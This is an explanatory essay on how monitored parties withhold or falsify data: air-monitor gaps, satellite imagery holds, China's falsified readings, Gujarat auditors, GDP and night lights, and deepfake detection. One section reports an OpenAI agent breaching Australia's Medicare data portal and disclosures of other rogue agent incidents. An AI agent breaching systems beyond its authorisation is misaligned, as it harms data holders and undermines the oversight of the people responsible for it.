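On 9 September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge, causing five days of traffic jams. The closure, which they called a traffic study, turned out to be political retribution, and the scandal became known as Bridgegate. A fine-particle monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in the decade since its installation.

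An EPA investigation blamed an equipment malfunction. Zou told Resources that he doubted this because other devices on the same roof seem to have kept working. Nobody has established that anyone switched the monitor off to hide the traffic fumes. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, so anyone who did would have had to know about the closure in advance.

In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) set the incident aside and asked whether this monitor tended to stop working when the authorities expected bad air. They used pollution alerts, the public warnings Zou had studied, as a sign of that expectation because local governments base them on their own forecasts. Jersey City had 37 alert days in the study period, some of them consecutive. The researchers kept only the first day of each episode, which left 21 alerts.

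For each alert, they looked at the 30 days before and after and calculated the capture rate, the share of days on which the monitor produced data. The rate was about 88% on days at least 11 days from the alert and 10 percentage points lower in the seven days centred on it. On the alert day and the day before, the rate was almost 29 points below the 88% baseline, a fall of about a third.

With only 21 alerts, such a difference could be a coincidence. To test this, the researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time with 21 false alert dates chosen at random. Only 1.4% of the random sets produced a difference as large as the real one in either direction.

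### Testing 1,359 monitors

Mu and colleagues repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data on six pollutants from 2004 to 2015. All were supposed to operate every day, at least in season. The test flagged about 159 of them (11.7%) at the usual 5% significance level.

Some of the 159 flagged monitors must be false alarms. At a 5% significance level, about 5% of monitors with no strategic shutdowns will be flagged by chance, which would be 68 out of 1,359. The excess over chance came from monitors that lost data around alerts, not from monitors that recorded more than usual, which is the pattern strategic shutdowns would produce. But this doesn't show which of the 159 were flagged by chance.

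The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the share of false discoveries when running many tests. It ranks the *N* results by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing is going on, starting with the smallest. It then finds the largest rank *k* for which:

p-value at rank k ≤ 0.05 × k / N

Everything up to that rank counts as a discovery, and on average no more than about 5% of the discoveries should be false. With this control, about 71 monitors remained, or 5.2%. The p-value cut-off for that many discoveries is roughly 0.003, so the Jersey City monitor, at 0.014, would not have qualified. The looser standard is fair for that monitor, though, because the researchers had reason to suspect it before they ran the test.

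Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors, although the test took no account of location. Phoenix had 23 flagged monitors out of 86, when chance alone would produce about four. Houston had 12 out of 49, while Chicago had one out of 29. This clustering suggests that regional agencies have something to do with the gaps. The evidence is weaker for some of the 14 areas because these counts use the looser standard. Los Angeles is on the list with four flagged monitors out of 72, about what chance would produce.

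Monitors in counties that had violated a federal air-quality limit were 64% more likely to be flagged than monitors elsewhere in the same state. Those counties have the most to gain from a cleaner record. But they probably also issue more alerts, which would make a real pattern easier to detect there.

Mu and colleagues also looked for innocent causes of the gaps. They tested bad weather, which might both damage equipment and trap pollution, but three kinds of machine-learning model failed to predict the gaps from weather data. American air is also not dirty enough to overload the instruments. Fine-particle monitors can measure at least 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and more than 99% of the daily readings were below 100.

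Two EPA specialists offered Mu and colleagues a benign explanation for the findings. Local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance when they expect a pollution episode, so that the equipment is ready. The researchers replied that this does not fit the data, because any such maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks they were being prepared for. In Jersey City, the capture rate began to fall before the alert, as the specialists' explanation would predict, but it was lowest on the alert day and the day before, when a freshly serviced monitor should have been running.

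Repairs that overran could produce this pattern without any intent to deceive. The officials agreed that it would be worth telling the agencies concerned that their data look "different", without accusing them of wrongdoing. The officials seemed much less worried about strategic behaviour by governments than by companies.

The record is misleading whatever the reason for the gaps. Mu and colleagues used nearby monitors to estimate that fine-particle levels at the flagged sites exceeded 15 micrograms, the annual limit at the time, on 23% of the missing days. At sites that weren't flagged, levels on the missing days appeared similar to those on the recorded days.

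### What to put in the gap

A regulator can remove the reward for withholding data by filling each gap with an unfavourable value. In the earlier example, suppose the highest reading on the 80 recorded days was 25. If the regulator enters 25 for each of the 10 missing days, the average becomes (80 × 11 + 10 × 25) / 90, or 12.6. This is below the true average of 13.1 but above the limit of 12, so the site gains nothing by hiding its worst days. Any value above 20 would have put the average over the limit.

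A fairer method is to estimate what the monitor would have recorded. Mu and colleagues did this with inverse distance weighting, which averages the readings of other monitors within 20 miles and gives closer ones more weight:

estimate = sum of (reading / distance) / sum of (1 / distance)

If a monitor 5 miles away reads 30 and another 20 miles away reads 20, the estimate is (30/5 + 20/20) / (1/5 + 1/20), or 28. The table applies both methods to the site in the example and to an honest site whose monitor broke down on 10 ordinary days.

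| Treatment of the 10 missing days | Site that hid its worst days (true average 13.1) | Site with an innocent breakdown (true average 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 11.0, passes | 11.0, passes |
| Fill with the highest recorded value (25) | 12.6, fails | 12.6, fails |
| Fill from nearby monitors (28 and 11) | 12.9, fails | 11.0, passes |

Readings from nearby monitors lead to the right conclusion about both sites here, but they are not always available. When Mu and colleagues tested this way of filling gaps on days with real readings, it explained 81% of the variation in fine particles. It could fill only 39% of the gaps, because the rest were at monitors with no working neighbour close enough.

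The neighbouring monitors may also belong to the same agency. Many of the fine-particle monitors that narrowly escaped being flagged stood close to flagged ones, which suggests that gaps sometimes spread across a whole area. An agency that switched off several monitors together would remove the evidence needed to fill the gaps, so its other monitors are not an independent source. Satellite measurements are independent, and Mu and colleagues added an assessment of them to the 2026 version of their paper.

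The US Acid Rain Program penalizes gaps in emissions data. Power plants in this emissions-trading scheme need allowances for the sulphur dioxide they emit, so reporting higher emissions costs them money. Each plant measures its own emissions continuously and must fill any gaps using a fixed formula. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out this formula, which gets harsher as gaps become longer or more frequent.

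| Share of hours with valid data | Value to enter for a short gap | Value to enter for a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | At least the level exceeded in only 10% of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 8 hours) | At least the level exceeded in only 5% of the last 720 valid hours |
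| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

The rule is lenient about an occasional short breakdown, so a brief spike could also go undetected. A plant that exploited this often would lose valid hours and move into a harsher tier. A plant with pollution controls can also get a lower substitute value by showing that the controls were working during the gap.

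An EPA analysis (2021) found that only 0.6% of operating hours at 3,963 generating units in power plants had missing or invalid data in 2015–2019. The EPA attributes this to the incentive, which is plausible. But power plants and county air monitors differ in their equipment and staffing, so comparing this figure with the 25% allowance doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

A penalty rule can be unfair to anyone whose data are missing for an innocent reason, like the second site in the table. In spring 2020, many power plants could not run the required quality tests because the pandemic kept outside contractors away. Their instruments still worked, but the plants would have had to discard good measurements and report substitute values up to the maximum possible. The EPA temporarily let them keep the real data, according to its *Frequent Questions About Quality-Assurance Requirements During the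 COVID-19 National Emergency*. To prevent abuse, the agency required each plant to report a delayed test within five working days and explain the delay, and it published the plants' names.

A penalty rule would also hurt organisations with old equipment or few technicians more than rich ones. If the EPA applied such a rule to county air monitors, much of the cost would fall on local factories, which had no control over the gaps in the data. Mu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use estimates of the missing values to decide where to investigate, which would give the local agency a chance to explain the gaps before anyone punishes it.

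### Satellite images of a war

Gaps in the data are hard to penalize when a national government wants the data withheld, because a penalty requires an authority that can impose it. Satellites are normally a good way around this problem, but many commercial satellites belong to American companies, and in 2026 the US government asked such companies to withhold images of a war it was fighting.

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, photographs most of the world's land about once a day with more than 200 satellites. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, journalists used its images to report damage to American bases and investigate the bombing of a school in Minab. On 6 March, Planet imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, as CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) recounts. A few days later, it extended the delay to 14 days and added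 all of Iran, as Arana (2026) also reports in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*.

On 4 April, Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely. It said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, according to Shakil (2026). The hold covered images taken since about 9 March. Planet said it would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

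Planet restored access in early July. Кенер (2026) reports in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* that the release covered about 250,000 images, which document damage to almost 800 Iranian military sites. According to the trade publication SatNews, Planet's satellites had kept taking pictures throughout, while software blocked customers from seeing them. Researchers could therefore reconstruct much of what they had missed, whereas they could not recover readings from an air monitor that someone had switched off.

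In November, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was putting new pressure on satellite companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). At the start of December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that commercial companies were again limiting images of the Middle East.

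#### Security or embarrassment?

The official reason is security. Planet said in March that it wanted to prevent adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. The later restrictions have a similar rationale. NEWSru.co.il reports that administration officials and members of Congress fear Iran will use the images to target American military sites. A recent picture could show where aircraft are parked or whether an earlier strike hit its target.

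Critics accept that this danger is real but doubt that it justifies an indefinite hold. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay is enough to prevent targeting. He guessed that the real reason for going further was embarrassing revelations about the war. *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026) reports that Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit, thought the hold would affect Americans' understanding of the war more than it would affect the fighting.

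Iran also had other sources of images. It has acquired a Chinese-built satellite, and the US government has imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company. These facts weaken the security argument but don't refute it, because Planet's daily coverage could still have added to what Iran had.

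None of this proves the government's motive. Several US agencies declined to comment or did not respond to CJR, and the critics said they were guessing or drawing on their general view of the administration. The hold would have concealed embarrassing damage even if officials had ordered it only to protect soldiers.

The decision was also harder to challenge because the government made a voluntary request instead of issuing a formal order. American satellite companies need a federal licence, which allows the government to order them to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power, and since 2020 its rules have included a promise to limit any restriction to the smallest area and shortest time necessary. It is unclear whether those limits apply to voluntary requests.

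A company that sells to the government will find such a request hard to refuse, and defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, also limited access but said the government had not asked it to.

#### Where investigators turned

The delay did the most harm in the first one to three days after a strike, when governments and witnesses often disagree about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat said the group had to qualify its findings more carefully without recent images, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Such a gap can also become a data void, in which unreliable material dominates search results because little reliable material exists on the subject.

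Investigators found substitutes. They bought detailed images from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and others from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. They also used the European Union's Copernicus satellites, whose images are less detailed. Reuters used Copernicus images to identify a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island, and Bellingcat used the satellites' radar data to map damage across the region.

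The Washington Post also used images from Iran, which had released pictures of more than a hundred strikes on facilities of the United States and its partners. Iran had an interest in exaggerating the damage, and fake satellite images of the war were circulating, so the reporters compared the Iranian pictures with older Planet images and recent ones from Copernicus. They concluded that the pictures appeared genuine. In all, they counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the public knew about. They found ten of the structures in older Planet images, not in the Iranian pictures.

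These substitutes weakened the American restrictions, but they took more time and money and could not match Planet's daily coverage. Some reporters told CJR about stories they could not pursue. An automated system that counts damaged buildings can also give the same total for a place with no new images as for a place with no damage, so its operators need to show the two separately.

### A breach disclosed months later

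Data that arrive late can also mislead a watchdog. In June 2026, an AI agent operated by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the breach's direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

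The delay alone does not show that OpenAI was trying to hide anything, since a company may need weeks to notice that an agent has misbehaved and more time to work out what it did. But anyone who assessed the safety of such agents in July or August using only public reports would have missed the case.

Late disclosure can also create a false trend. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A chart of these cases by month would show a fall after June. That could mean that the agents had improved or that OpenAI had not yet disclosed later cases.

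A watchdog can reduce this error by recording when each incident happened as well as when the company disclosed it. If past cases typically took three months to emerge, it should treat its data for the latest three months as incomplete. A legal deadline for disclosure would shorten the delay, but most deadlines would have to run from the day the company discovered the incident. The company's records usually show that date, so a regulator would need the power to inspect them.

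## False readings and compromised monitors

A false reading is harder for an auditor to notice than a gap in the data, because nothing appears to be missing. A monitored party can produce a false reading by changing the air or object that the sensor measures, changing the number afterwards, or winning over the organisation that runs the instrument. China's air monitoring offers evidence on all three. The central government repeatedly changed the system to stop local officials from cheating, so researchers could compare the readings before and after each change.

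### Water sprays and cotton

According to China's environment ministry, spraying water near the sensors was a common trick among cities with air-quality targets, because it lowers the reading for fine particles. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how local officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. The officials had an app that showed how their district's air ranked against others, and when it ranked poorly, they looked for ways to lower the readings. If the readings looked suspiciously low, the officials sometimes took the cotton out and put it back when pollution rose.

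No check on the software or the data connection would reveal a blocked sampler, because the instrument correctly measures the air that reaches it. But someone has to visit each station, perhaps repeatedly, and may leave physical evidence or appear on camera. The blocked sampler's readings may also differ from those of nearby samplers.

Spraying can be hard to distinguish from the dust suppression that many Chinese cities openly ordered near their monitors. Unlike dust suppression, which cleans the air for people nearby, spraying water at the instrument cleans little more than the air it samples.

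Changing the number afterwards takes much less work. Regulators told Greenstone, He and colleagues that selective reporting and deliberate misreporting were the typical methods (*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, 2022). The researchers suspect that spraying, which gets more press coverage, was less common in routine reporting.

### When the readings went straight to Beijing

Until 2012, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower figure. The automated stations sent their readings straight to the central government, and the new system raised an alert when readings from nearby stations didn't match.

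Greenstone and colleagues used the switch to test whether the bureaus had been honest. A city's air doesn't get dirtier because its monitor has a new data connection, so honest reports should have continued at about the same level. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the readings before the switch and another to the readings after it, then measures the gap between the two on the day itself. In simplified form:

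reported pollution = J × (1 if automated, otherwise 0) + trend before or after the switch + station, season and weather effects + error

J is the jump. The trends account for gradual changes, such as a growing economy or a slow clean-up, so only something that changed abruptly around the same date could produce a false jump.

The test covered PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre after automation, which is 35% of the new average level. The old reports had therefore left out roughly a third of the pollution.

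The 654 comparisons are not fully independent, because each city automated all its stations on the same day. Also, 84 of the cities switched at one of two government deadlines, 1 January 2013 or 1 January 2014. Other things can change at New Year, so Greenstone and colleagues had to rule out a real rise in pollution. They found no jump in satellite measurements, the weather or the readings that American consulates took in five Chinese cities. The PM10 instruments were also the same before and after the switch.

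The other pollutants help identify the motive. PM10 determined a city's official air pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from falsifying the other readings. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose only 6% after automation, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change. A purely technical cause would probably have affected all three.

Greenstone and colleagues also ran the test separately for 74 cities with sufficiently complete data. Reported PM10 rose by a statistically significant amount in 33 of them, when chance alone would have produced about two. The jump exceeded 75 micrograms per cubic meter in 12 cities. Underreporting was more common in poorer cities and more polluted ones. The share of a city's officials convicted of corruption predicted underreporting poorly, so an auditor who checked only cities known for corruption would have missed much of the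 falsification.

Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up with different weather data and statistical controls. With alternative weather data, they found a jump in the satellite measurements for one subset of stations, but it was too small to matter.

The false figures had also misled the public. Online searches for anti-haze face masks roughly tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%. Some of this may reflect publicity about the new system. The increases were larger in cities that had underreported pollution, which suggests that residents were also reacting to the more accurate figures.

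### Doing business with the operator

Local bureaus still ran and maintained the stations after automation, so in late 2015 the environment ministry invited private companies to take over nearly all of the stations for 2016–2018. It divided the cities into 12 lots and awarded two to each of six companies.

The ministry had considered the risk of capture, in which an operator comes to serve the city it monitors. It paid the companies' operating costs, so no city paid its own monitor. Each company ran stations in several provinces, which made close ties with local officials less likely, and none of the six ran the stations in its home city.

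But the ministry left the companies free to sell other things to the cities they monitored. Most of these sales were for additional monitoring stations in industrial zones and less urban areas, which a city might legitimately need. Fisman and colleagues compared each city's contracts with its assigned operator to its contracts with the other five companies, before and after the reform. They included only city-company pairs that did business at least once in 2015–2018. Before the reform, the chance of a contract in a given quarter was 12.5%. Afterwards, it rose by 16.6 percentage points more for assigned operators than for the other companies. With fewer controls, the difference is 10.4 points.

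The increase was concentrated in cities whose leaders still had a realistic chance of promotion. Chinese city leaders are unlikely to be promoted after the age of 57. The researchers found no effect in cities where the party secretary was 58 or older at the time of the 2018 National People's Congress, when many promotions take place.

After a city signed a contract with the operator of its pollution monitors, reported pollution fell by 3.3–5%, depending on the measure, but satellite estimates of fine particles did not change significantly. The two had moved together before the contract. Fisman and colleagues conclude that cities were buying favourable readings, probably without an explicit agreement.

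This evidence is circumstantial, and the researchers did not catch any operator falsifying data. An innocent explanation is that cities got to know the company running their local stations and so bought from it more often. That familiarity would probably have grown gradually, but the contracts increased suddenly. It also wouldn't explain why the reported pollution fell.

The satellite estimates face a harder objection because they average the air within 10 kilometres of each station. The cleaner zone around China's automated monitors reached only about 3 kilometres, so it covered about 9% of that area. A 5% fall in pollution there would lower the satellite average by less than half a percent. It is therefore hard to tell from the satellite estimates whether a reading was falsified or the air right around the station was really cleaned up. In both cases, the station's readings would be a poor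 guide to the city's air.

Rain washes particles out of the air and normally lowers the readings, but it lowered them less after a city signed a contract with its operator. The smaller drop is another clue, since one would expect it if someone was already spraying water near the sensors on dry days.

The lower readings may have affected which firms the authorities punished. About 3% of the industrial firms in the data received a penalty for air pollution in an average quarter. After a contract, the rate rose by 1.8 percentage points for firms 30–45 kilometres from a monitor, too far away to influence it much, and fell slightly for firms within 15 kilometres. Firms close to the monitors were larger and emitted more, so enforcement had shifted towards smaller polluters.

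#### How much of the improvement was lost

Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65–130% of the reform's improvement in air quality in the affected cities. They looked at cities that were relatively polluted to begin with and compared satellite data from the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Fine particles fell by about 0.56 micrograms less in cities that had signed a contract with their operator. For comparison, they took an estimate by Axbard and Deng that China's real-time monitoring programme had lowered fine particles by 0.42–0.86 micrograms:

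0.56 / 0.86 ≈ 65%  and  0.56 / 0.42 ≈ 130%

A figure above 100% would mean the air ended up dirtier than it would have been without the reform. The range is rough because the comparison figure comes from the earlier introduction of real-time monitoring, not from the handover to private companies. The cities also chose whether to sign contracts, and those that did were larger and more polluted, so they may have developed differently even without them.

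Even so, the falsification had become much smaller. Automation exposed underreporting of about a third, while contracts with the operators lowered the readings by 5% at most. The two figures cover different cities and pollutants, but the gap is large enough to suggest that sending readings straight to Beijing stopped most of the falsification.

### Auditors paid by the factories

The conflict of interest was more direct in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor known for strictness would lose customers. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although the necessary measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

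Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four elements:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
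- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' results earned more, with pay ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors that they might do so. The results for particles in chimney smoke were striking. The auditors had put only 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers put 59% above it. The auditors' figures were also bunched just below the limit:

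| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

A factory may clean its smoke just enough to comply, so bunching below a limit doesn't prove fraud. But if the factories had done this, the engineers would have found the same bunching. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because it was cheaper for the auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure the real one.

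The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all the pollutants. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued, as the table shows.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a modest reduction compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for large violations.

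Duflo and colleagues introduced the four elements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that each would be weak alone. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the repeat measurements.

China's reform shared two of the Gujarat experiment's four elements, since the central government both assigned and paid the operators. This evidently did not keep them independent while cities could reward them in other ways. In Gujarat, a second set of people also measured the same smoke, and they came from colleges that never audited these plants. In a comparable check in China, inspectors from elsewhere would set up their own instruments beside a station without warning. But the Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and factories might eventually have found indirect ways to reward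 the new auditors too.

Fisman and colleagues suggest that the Chinese government could have limited the operators' other business with the cities they monitored. But companies with the right expertise might then not bid to run the stations, because they also want to sell equipment and services to those cities.

### Economic growth and night lights

A central government can send inspectors to its cities, but nobody can send inspectors to a national government that falsifies its own statistics. Governments are tempted to falsify gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, because citizens, investors and lenders use it to judge them. The statistical office that calculates GDP is usually part of the government being judged.

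Economists therefore look for signs of growth that governments can't easily alter. One is the light that satellites record at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used this light to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth more than democracies do.

The method relies on an elasticity, the percentage change in GDP that goes with a 1% change in light. In simplified form, Martinez estimated:

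log(GDP) = β × log(light) + δ × log(light) × autocracy + country, year and other effects + error

β is the elasticity in the most democratic countries, and δ measures how much it rises as a country becomes more autocratic. Suppose that 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies but 4% more in autocracies. If light reflects real growth equally well in both, autocracies are reporting a third more growth than they should.

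Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their economic growth by about 35%, based on data from 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. An autocracy whose economy grew by 2% would typically report 2.7%, according to a research summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

The weak point is the assumption that light and growth are related in the same way everywhere. An autocracy might grow through industries that produce much value but little light. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez tested several such explanations, including differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistical offices. None accounted for the result.

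The draft also found that the discrepancy was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in the year before an election or when growth was low. Among poor countries, it appeared only after they became too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid and so no longer gained money by looking poor. It appeared in investment and government spending, which statisticians estimate largely from the government's own information, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record. Differences in how economies use light would not easily produce this combination of results.

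#### Criticisms and other estimates

The size of the exaggeration is less certain than its existence. The draft, which covered 179 countries up to 2008, estimated that the most autocratic governments overstated their growth rates by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. The published version's estimate corresponds to a factor of about 1.35.

The satellite data have flaws too. Gibson (2020), in *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer*, points out that in the older series, which Martinez used, the images are blurred, the sensors lacked calibration, and very bright places all receive the same maximum value, which hides further growth in city centres. Newer satellite data predicted GDP much better across almost 300 European regions. The errors in the older data would bias a comparison between regimes only if they differed systematically between autocracies and democracies. In the draft, Martinez found that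 the result held after corrections for the maximum value and for changes of satellite.

Democracies are also an imperfect standard of honesty. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) used night lights to study democracies and found that governments gained support after overstating growth. An overstatement of about 1% preceded a 0.5% rise in the share of people intending to vote for the government. Martinez's method measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies, so the 35% excludes any exaggeration common to both.

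### What a discrepancy proves about one country

The average exaggeration for a group of countries doesn't show which of them are lying. Suppose 100 autocracies all grew by 2%. The average exaggeration would be 35% if they all reported 2.7%, but also if 65 told the truth and 35 reported 4%. In the second case, someone who marked down every autocracy's figure by the same proportion would be wrong about all 100.

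Comparing one country's lights with its GDP does not settle the question either, because both measurements contain ordinary errors. Myanmar's military government reported average growth of 10% a year in 1992–2006, but the estimate from the country's lights was 3.3%, which looks like exaggeration by the government. Over the same period, Burundi's official figures showed its economy shrinking by 0.3% a year, while the estimate from its lights was growth of 2.9%, according to *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013). A government would rarely invent a recession, so poor statistics are a more likely explanation for Burundi's gap, and they could explain part of Myanmar's too.

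Official figures can vary widely even before anyone compares them with satellite data. Goes, a researcher at Colorado State University, found that the World Bank published four different values for Equatorial Guinea's growth in 2000, from 1.47% to 18.2%. *Illuminating Economic Growth* (Hu and Yao, 2019) uses night lights to estimate the uncertainty in official GDP and allows the error to depend on a country's statistical capacity. With this approach, an analyst can call a figure unreliable without accusing anyone of falsifying it.

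Economists have used night lights to reach opposite conclusions about China. In Martinez's draft, China's official figures imply that its economy more than tripled between 1992 and 2008, while the corrected figures imply that it grew to a little under two and a half times its original size. The correction is based on how autocracies in general differ from democracies, so it is not a separate measurement of the Chinese economy.

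The dispute became prominent in 2015, when China's stock market crashed and its currency fell. Official growth slowed only from 7.2% to 6.8%, and many journalists doubted the figures, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night lights to weight various economic indicators, then combined the indicators into an estimate of growth. They found no sign of a sharp contraction in late 2015, and their results were consistent with growth higher than the official rate. They concentrated on later years than Martinez did, so both could be right about their own periods. But a watchdog could not treat either estimate as proof of what Chinese statisticians had done.

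A stronger case that a particular government falsified its data requires a closer comparison. In Argentina, the economist Alberto Cavallo checked official inflation against prices from online retailers, which measure nearly the same thing as the official index. In China, Greenstone and colleagues knew the date on which falsification became harder, so they could compare each city's data just before and after it. Researchers can also test a method on cases where they already know the answer. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares cities' reported GDP with their night lights and checks how the measure behaves in documented cases of local falsification.

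### Training a model on false records

A machine-learning model treats whatever is common in its training data as normal, including false readings. Suppose the regulator in Gujarat had trained a model on the old audit reports to predict whether a plant met the limit for particles. A model that predicted compliance every time would agree with 93% of the auditors' readings but only 41% of the engineers'. Holding back some of the audit reports to test the model, as developers usually do, would not reveal the problem because those reports contain the same kind of false readings.

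A model built to detect unusual readings could do even more harm. In the old reports, readings just below the limit were typical and readings above it were rare, so the model would tend to flag the few auditors who reported violations and miss those who invented their figures.

False records can also contaminate data that appear independent. Fisman and colleagues chose not to use a detailed set of pollution maps because its makers had used machine learning to combine satellite images with readings from China's ground monitors. If an operator had lowered those readings, the maps could have contained part of the same error. A watchdog therefore could not use the maps as a fully independent check on the monitors.

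A model can sometimes help correct false readings. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network on data from after automation to estimate PM10 from satellite measurements and the weather. They then used it to estimate what the monitors should have shown earlier. The corrected average was 29% higher than the reported one. The method assumes that PM10 had the same relationship to satellite measurements and the weather in both periods. If cities began to clean the air around their monitors after automation, as other research suggests, the network would have been trained on readings that were somewhat too low for the wider area, and its corrections would be too small.

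Even when the training data are clean, it matters who operates the watchdog. In China, the opportunity to cheat shifted from officials who handled the numbers to companies that ran the monitoring stations. The operator of an AI watchdog has even more ways to influence the result, since it may choose the training data, set the threshold for an alert and update the software. A government that hires a company to look for corruption in its ministries should therefore find out what else the company sells to those ministries.

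The remedies from Gujarat could work here too. An outside body, such as a parliament's audit office, could choose and pay the operator, and reviewers who do no business with the ministries could re-examine a random sample of cases. The sample needs to include cases the software did not flag, since an operator can most easily help a ministry by leaving its misconduct unflagged.

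## Fabricated images, audio and video

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that it appears to show something real. A city that wants to falsify an air-quality reading needs access to the monitor or help from the people who run it, but anyone can make a deepfake of an air strike and post it where journalists and automated watchdogs look for evidence. A monitored party can use deepfakes to invent an event, exaggerate one or frame a rival. It can also claim that a real recording is a deepfake, which takes no technical skill.

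Fact-checkers and human rights groups increasingly run suspicious files through automated detectors. The detectors can be very accurate on clean files, but files containing evidence of misconduct are rarely clean.

### What a detector measures

Many detectors look for traces that AI generators leave behind. Image generators typically start from random noise, remove it step by step and enlarge the result, which leaves faint patterns in the fine detail. People can't see these patterns, but software can isolate the fine detail and search for them.

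Other detectors look for inconsistencies, such as changes between video frames that don't resemble real motion. Some recent ones use vision-language models, which process images and text together, to assess whether a scene makes sense. Many of these also produce a written explanation of the result.

A detector can also check whether a recording matches verified samples of the person it supposedly shows. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, describes person-of-interest systems, in which the user supplies these samples for a public figure. This is little help with someone who has rarely appeared in public recordings, such as a local journalist in Venezuela whose case they mention.

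Finally, a company can build a watermark into whatever its generator produces. Google's watermark, SynthID, is invisible to the eye, but Google's software can find it. Such a detector only has to find a signal that the company put there, rather than judge whether a picture looks real.

### What reposting removes

Social media platforms and messaging apps compress uploaded videos, mainly by discarding fine detail that viewers would hardly notice. Many traces of AI generation are in that detail. Each time someone downloads a video and posts it on another platform, that platform compresses it again.

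*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them made or altered with current AI tools. Each video first went through between 1 and 20 rounds of simulated reposting, with compression settings taken from real uploads to six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X. With each detector set to flag only 1% of the real videos, the best one caught 14% of the fakes.

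To find out why, they ran some of the detectors on the same videos before and after reposting. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake video as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

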